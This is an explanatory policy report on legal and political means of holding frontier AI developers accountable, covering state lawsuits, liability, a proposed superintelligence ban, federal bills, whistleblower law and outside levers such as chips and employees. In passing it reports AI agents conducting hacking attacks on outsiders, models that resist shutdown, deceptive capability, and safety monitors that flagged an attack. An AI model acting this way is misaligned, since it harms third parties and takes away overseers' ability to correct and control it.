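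An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. A California appeals court used nuisance law in this way in 2017, when it held three companies responsible for the danger from lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted decades earlier while knowing it was poisonous. Bonta can argue that OpenAI also knew of the danger. OpenAI can reply that it was testing its models to learn how dangerous they were, and that less testing could make the public less safe. No court had ruled on the claims when he filed them.

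Bonta's lawsuit is some evidence against the fear that governments will not act against companies they depend on for money. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Lawsuits that ask for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders supervise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the developers admit the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it, and conclude that "Defendants must be stopped" (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive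 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

The groups rely on a Californian law that requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time on the threat it is suing over, so the groups may meet it. They will find it harder to persuade one judge to halt the work of five of the world's most valuable companies because of a disaster that has not happened. Bonta and Uthmeier can at least point to a particular attack, and as attorneys general they do not have to show a loss of their own.

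### What an injured person has to prove

A person harmed by an AI system can usually sue for negligence or over a defective product. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and was careless. In a product case, she has to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. In both, she also has to prove that the carelessness or defect caused her injury, which is difficult if someone chose to act on what a chatbot said.

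In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Altman, saying ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms of use. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims proceed in a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, and treated the app as a product for that purpose. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on whether the chatbot was to blame.

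At least eight American states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. British Columbia is suing the company over a mass shooting at a school because OpenAI did not report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. That claim depends partly on whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn the police about its users, which would require it to monitor them more closely.

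Recent legal changes help plaintiffs. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though a developer such as OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care. New European rules, which apply to products first sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, injured people do not have to prove carelessness, and a judge may presume a defect if the technology is too complicated for them to prove one.

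### Harm too large to pay for

Lawsuits encourage care because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. This incentive fails if the harm is greater than everything the company owns. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worth the cost. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm. Even if Anthropic could sell itself for the $1.5 trillion at which it went public, it could pay for the harm from only about 115,000 deaths.

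Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and reduces the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefits are

For the public: 0.1% × $13 trillion = $13 billion

For the company's owners: 0.1% × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion

The precaution is well worth its cost for the public, but owners who cared only about money would not pay for it. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue and there would be no court to hear the case.

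Insurance often helps hold companies accountable, because insurers can pay large claims and require precautions before providing coverage. Anthropic told investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

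Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller risks, which leaves them no reason to inspect the companies that create those risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in ordinary business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money to do so. The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural candidate for such damages. But the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, which may be small in a near miss and so limit the award.

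### When executives pay personally

An executive is generally personally liable for his company's wrongdoing only if he took part in it, ordered it or approved it. Plaintiffs can sue a chief executive, as the Raines sued Altman, but they must connect him to the particular decision that caused the harm. This is harder in a large company, where several teams may have tested a model before its release.

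The FTC can also bind individuals. In 2023 it finalised an order against James Cory Rellas, the head of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, after poor security exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. If he runs another company that handles enough people's data, he must set up a security programme there. A similar order against the head of an AI company would at least still apply at the next company they ran.

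Shareholders can sue directors and senior managers who made no good-faith effort to monitor a vital risk. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. Any damages normally go to the company, not the victims. The directors of OpenAI or Anthropic could point to their safety committees and evaluators, so plaintiffs would probably need evidence that the directors knowingly ignored warnings.

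Leaders of AI developers face their clearest personal liability when their company sells shares. Under American securities law, executives who sign a misleading prospectus can owe investors money, as can the company's directors. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing describes risks, including models that resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Disclosing this danger helps protect Anthropic's leaders from investors' claims, but it does not protect members of the public who face the same danger.

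### Power the laws do not limit

None of these laws limits how much power a developer or its leader may hold. SB 53 defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, so it would not cover a leader who used AI to dominate elections without hurting anyone. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to society as a whole. But the code of practice that most large developers have signed requires them to focus mainly on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, the last of which is the closest to concentration of power. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these systems are among the most useful to someone planning a coup.

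California's requirement to report on internal use covers models that outsiders never see. But developers write the required summaries themselves, and the summaries cover only catastrophic risks. The attorney general could learn that a strong model exists but not that only the chief executive has unrestricted use of it.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) concludes that concentration does not by itself violate any right under European human rights law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so citizens generally cannot use it directly to challenge a company's decisions. Marciniak thinks competition law is necessary but not sufficient, and wants people to have enforceable ways to get decisions reviewed. He is a physicist and his article is a broad review of other work, but his point about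 the Charter is uncontroversial.

These laws can make leaders explain themselves and make their companies pay, but hardly any can remove a leader. The main exception is for misleading investors. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of misleading Tesla's shareholders and asked the court to bar him from running any listed company, but it dropped that demand when he settled. No regulator has a comparable power over an executive who is honest with shareholders but endangers the public.

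## Proposed bans, licences and agreements

No American or European law requires a developer to get permission before it trains a stronger model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would require permission and ban some models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Act on 23 September as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bills went to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee, according to The Standard, and have stayed there. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

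### What the Act would forbid

The Act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of such destruction or disempowerment. The Act therefore comes closer than any law in force to addressing an AI-enabled coup. But that example would not cover a president who used obedient AI to audit his opponents, because he would not be overthrowing the government.

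The Act would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* also lists the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. An adviser who helped draft the bill says the aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement.

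Work on other advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A system is "advanced" if its training took at least 10^25 operations, the same order of magnitude as the EU's threshold. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Without an exception for repairs, developers could not retrain a model even to remove a dangerous fault.

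The pause could last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who liked them could end it early with weak rules.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

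Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting on their own. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit its assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Unlike nearly all existing laws, this one could remove the head of an AI company against the wishes of its shareholders and directors.

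### Which existing models the threshold would catch

A common way to estimate the operations needed to train a language model is to multiply its parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The table gives figures for four models and compares the Act's threshold with the higher one in California's SB 53. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same formula as Llama's and counts only the parameters the model uses for each token.

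| Model | Released | Estimated operations | At least 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed that threshold too, though their developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

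DeepSeek-V3 shows a weakness in the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it generally did better than Llama 3.1 with less than a tenth of the computing. If better methods keep tripling the effectiveness of each unit of computing every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a developer could match a model two years later with a ninth of the operations. The secretary would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models, and the department would then have many more developers to supervise.

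### Whether a court could apply the definition

Judges would have trouble applying "most domains or tasks" because somebody would have to decide which tasks count, and whether to compare the system with an average person or a leading expert. A prosecutor could cite how well the leading models break into computers, while the defence could cite Hong's six models, which fell short at ordinary office work.

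The sponsors have narrowed the wording once. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Several chatbots now on sale might have met that definition.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in a criminal law than in an ordinary regulation, because the US Constitution entitles people to fair warning of what could send them to prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges could not tell how much risk was enough. Caleb Max, who heads an industry group that wants business-friendly AI laws, calls the Act's penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. The requirement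 of recklessness reduces the problem a little, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who did not foresee what her model would do should be safe from conviction.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, favours a definition based on whether a system could disempower humanity, because it targets the danger without requiring Congress to predict how such a system would work. But nobody can safely test for that ability. Experts could testify about parts of it, such as breaking into networks, but they would probably disagree about whether those parts together would be enough to disempower humanity.

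The list of precursors would be easier to apply, and today's models may already meet it. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress is arguably a case of AI greatly accelerating research. Max says some executives could claim to have passed the Act's threshold already, which would make the Act a de facto ban on AI.

A more workable law would let the department test a system and declare it forbidden, allow the company to appeal, and punish only people who carried on afterwards. Everyone would then know what was forbidden before they could be punished for it, but the dangerous system would already exist.

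### Whether the department would concentrate power

The secretary would decide which companies could build advanced AI, see their plans before the public did, and be able to shut down their systems. The president would choose the secretary and could dismiss him at any time. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a president could plausibly deny a charter to a company that had criticised him.

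The department would not train its own models, but if its inspectors kept copies of every company's best model, officials might have better AI than any single developer. It would be safer for inspectors to test models on the companies' computers.

Congress has split this kind of power before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a new five-member commission. No more than three members may belong to one party. A president would find such a commission harder to use against his enemies than a cabinet department, but he could still do it. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. The Act provides a board of scientific advisers, but it is a weak check because the secretary can ignore its advice.

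### Milder federal bills

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of the stricter ones was introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make developers submit their strongest models to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*), so it would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-4.

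A developer that refused would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The minimum is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so a rich company could choose to pay it rather than comply. Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy would also study ways of controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, which would transfer the technology to the state.

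Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft borrows much of its vocabulary from SB 53, including "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The draft also defines independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check developers' work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks Sanders and Casar are right to want fast action but neglect this kind of alternative.

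The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidelines. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would go further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users (Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*).

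### The fight over preemption

Blackburn's draft has a section on preemption, and its full name includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Obernolte has also long argued for a single national standard. Supporters of preemption say that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that Californian legislators should not regulate AI for people in Texas who never elected them.

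Opponents reply that the states have acted and Congress has not. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not abolish them himself, because an executive order does not override a valid state law.

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a minimum standard and let states go further, which is roughly what Amodei wants, or it can forbid states to add anything. A federal copy of SB 53 would extend its duties to the whole country under either approach, but the second would also cancel Illinois's audits and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

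Preemption can also take away injured people's right to sue. Charles Riegel sued the maker of a heart catheter that burst during an operation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of the device barred his claims under state law. If Congress created a licence for AI models with a similar preemption clause, developers might escape lawsuits like the Raine family's, and perhaps parts of California's case against OpenAI. The industry might accept a fairly strict federal law in return for that protection, so supporters of regulation could offer it in negotiations.

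### The administration's position

The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out compulsory licences before the release of new models, although it includes measures on national security. In June Trump also signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Such orders instruct federal agencies, but they cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president can revoke them.

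On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

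A company that broke the accord would therefore face bad publicity and an angry president, but no fine. It might still get into trouble with the FTC or its investors if it claimed to be keeping promises it had broken. A company that openly withdrew would avoid trouble with either.

The promised committees would also vary in strength. At Meta and xAI they would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg and Musk can replace.

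### What the new Congress can do

From 3 January 2027 Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and their committees will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Employees can normally answer a subpoena despite a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI's former staff could describe what evaluators did not see. If a witness refuses to cooperate, criminal prosecution depends on Trump's Justice Department. The Senate can also sue private witnesses to make them comply, but this is slower. A Democratic Senate can reject Trump's nominees to the agencies that deal with AI.

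New laws are much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need this many Republicans:

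| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

Four Republican senators might support compulsory testing, since Hawley already does. Thirty-one House Republicans are unlikely to defy Trump over a ban, and some Democrats may also oppose one. Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day. However, a ban has little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

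Spending bills partly avoid this problem. They also need the president's signature, but he can't run the government without them. In 1973 Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have stopped the bombing of Cambodia, then accepted a 15 August deadline for ending it because he needed the money. Congress could refuse to fund autonomous weapons that obey a single official, or forbid the Justice Department to spend money on challenging state AI laws. This works best for limiting the government's own actions, and gives Congress little control over a company that doesn't need federal money.

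### Agreements with China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits what either country may build, but the incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other.

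The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, the congressman compares this with Cold War agreements. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors looked for objects many metres long, with Americans watching the gates of a factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Soviets watching a plant in Utah.

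A limit on AI training would be harder to check, especially a low one. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A run that reached the Act's threshold in that time would need

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 2,900 chips

With their cooling and other equipment, these would use about 4 megawatts, far too little to fall under even the data centre ban in Trenton, Ohio. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts, and satellite images would almost certainly show a site that large. A higher limit would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would allow more dangerous models.

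Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for verifying that developers follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record. This works only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are. TSMC makes most of them, which helps, but China is building its own chip industry, and both China and the United States already own large numbers of untracked chips. Each government would also have to let foreigners into its data centres, probably including military ones, without letting them copy the models.

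Trump could make a political agreement with Xi by himself, but a formal treaty would need the support of 67 senators if all 100 voted. Other countries may act before there is a treaty. Pinsent Masons reports a call for a similar ban in Britain, and ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere.

### The case against a ban

Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose to China. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are only six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the department took three years to start work, Chinese developers could overtake American ones well before the pause ended. The sponsors want export controls to slow China down while the two governments negotiate. But the American pause would start at once, and the governments might never agree on a treaty.

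Roll Call reports that Casar has heard this objection, including from people in the industry. He answered that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it does not address China. Sanders gives a better answer when he argues that companies that admit they are losing control of their AI should not make it more advanced. If he is right about the danger, winning the race would be no protection. The sponsors could also meet the objection by making part of the pause depend on China accepting inspections, though this would delay that part.

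Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover many specialised tools. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train in 2024, a tenth of the threshold. But the pause would stop improvements to the general-purpose models that many scientists now use, so Castro is right that it would sacrifice real benefits.

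A ban might also push the work into secrecy. At about $30,000 a chip, the hardware for a run at the threshold would cost some $87 million, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but a large company or a government easily could. Such a run would be easy to hide in a country whose government wanted it hidden. An American company would find it harder to hide one as long as the work took many engineers, since any of them could report it and all of them would risk prison. Some might be glad to report it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI and thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

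## How long outside control would last

Geoffrey Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act on AI, according to Common Dreams. Many people who want to restrain AI developers share his sense that they can hold the companies to account now but may not be able to later.

The argument is that outsiders' legal and political power over a developer depends on what the developer needs from other people. A strike works because a company needs workers, and a court order works because banks, landlords and police obey the court. AI could do some of the work that developers now get from others. A developer that needed people less would have less reason to listen to them, and might be strong enough to stop them from regaining control. Anyone who accepts this should want to set up lasting controls while outsiders still have that power. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,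 argues that unless companies and governments prepare to slow AI down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to slow it by much worse means.

A means of control can also fail because nobody dares to use it. A government that ran its tax office on one company's AI could still order the company to close, but doing so would leave it without a working tax office.

| Lever | What it rests on | What would weaken it | Any sign of that yet? |
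|---|---|---|---|
| Employees refuse, resign or speak out | The company needs their skills | AI that does the research | Some. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still supervise it |
| Investors withhold money or vote against leaders | The company needs cash for computers | Large profits, or founders with most of the votes | Some. Anthropic's founders gained 50.1 per cent of general votes in November |
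| Governments restrict chips | Very few firms make advanced chips | Stockpiles, or chip factories run by AI | Little. Developers still depend on the same few suppliers |
| Utilities and local authorities refuse power or permits | Data centres need land and electricity | Private power stations, or more welcoming places | Some. xAI has run its own gas turbines in Memphis |
| Customers leave | The company needs revenue | AI that is worth more for internal research than for sale | Little. Sales still drive the companies' growth |
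| Courts and regulators give orders | Officials can enforce them | A government that cannot manage without the company's AI | Little. Developers fight orders in court but do not defy them |
| Voters change the government | The state needs citizens' taxes and work | AI companies that pay most taxes, and AI that does the state's work | Very little. AI companies are still a tiny part of the economy |

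The levers would not all fail together. A company could replace every researcher and still need electricity.

### Employees

Employees' influence over AI developers is the check most vulnerable to AI, because developers are trying to automate AI research before most other work. For now, these employees are hard to replace. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people.

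Staff have changed a company's policy before. In 2018, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after several thousand employees protested. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to remove its restrictions, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged the companies to stand together. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*), but OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon.

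The largest joint statement by AI employees so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026).

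The signatories want the ability to slow down but do not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagree about the tools for doing so. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be excessive. Google's Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

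The letter is good evidence that people who build AI worry about how fast it is developing, but weaker evidence that they can restrain their employers, because many of the employers agreed with it. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories do not threaten in the letter to resign if nothing happens.

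In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed, and the threat worked within days. Employees may side with a leader because they trust him or because their shares are worth more if he stays. Their power can therefore protect a leader from the people who are supposed to supervise him.

AI would weaken a threat to resign whichever side the staff were on. As a rough estimate, the work a company loses in a walkout is the share of staff who leave multiplied by the share of the work that only people can do. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go in 2023, or about 91 per cent. If people did all the work, the loss would have been

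91% × 100% = 91%

If AI did nine-tenths of the work, the same walkout would cost

91% × 10% ≈ 9%

The second figure is probably too low, because the remaining tenth might include choosing experiments or repairing failures, without which everything else would stop. Employees could then keep most of their power until AI took over the last essential tasks, and lose it very quickly afterwards. Until then, fewer and fewer people would hold that power, and a leader can win over twenty people more easily than seven hundred.

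### Whistleblowers

Employees who cannot stop a company can still warn outsiders about it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported it.

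American law protects employees of private companies mostly when they report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI engineer if she had told the government in June that the company's tests might let an agent attack outsiders.

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they concern a risk of catastrophe. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people it protects. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work might not qualify, though she could still use California's general protection for people who report suspected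 breaches of the law. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to colleagues with the power to act, but does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Connecticut has a narrower AI law that concentrates on internal reporting and whistleblower protection (Tam, *United States*).

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect contractors and current or former employees who warn of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would have six years to bring a claim. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no reward for reporting, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission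 can pay people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. A reward might matter to a researcher about to lose millions in shares.

When Anthropic went public, its staff gained another protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars listed companies from punishing employees who report that investors are being misled. An employee could use the law if Anthropic lied to shareholders about a dangerous model, but not if Anthropic told them the truth and released the model anyway.

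The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove it had another reason. An employee can go to the press if the authorities fail to act within a set time, or at once if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of EU law, and the AI Act exempts much research and testing. The directive also leaves national security to member states. Most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, where a dismissed employee would normally have to rely on American law.

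OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows a gap in these laws. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed them two days after promising in the White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). All three deny sharing anything confidential. Even if they are right, SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to private researchers.

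Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Their letter says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Under a good whistleblower law, the employees might have taken their warning to a regulator early enough for the regulator to act.

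Sharma and Monalisa, two policy researchers, argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out. Automation makes their point more urgent, because whistleblower law is useless if no employees are left to see what is happening. Automatic monitors might do some of this watching. In a replay of the July attack, OpenAI's new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI controls those monitors, and a monitor will alert outsiders only if its owner sets it up to.

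### Chips and government orders

The need for chips and electricity should outlast the need for researchers. Governments have also shown that they can act quickly with existing laws. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. It lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Anthropic obeyed, but it kept the models, as it would under an EU recall.

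Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to add three bills to the annual defence package. The bills would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Senator Elizabeth Warren says officials should be able to tell which country any exported chip has gone to. Similar tracking inside the United States would help a later government find an unreported training run.

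Outside control of AI developers depends on how the people who hold it use it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. A president with that much influence over the main supplier of AI chips could favour one developer as easily as restrain another. Politics may also weaken Congress's own means of control. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

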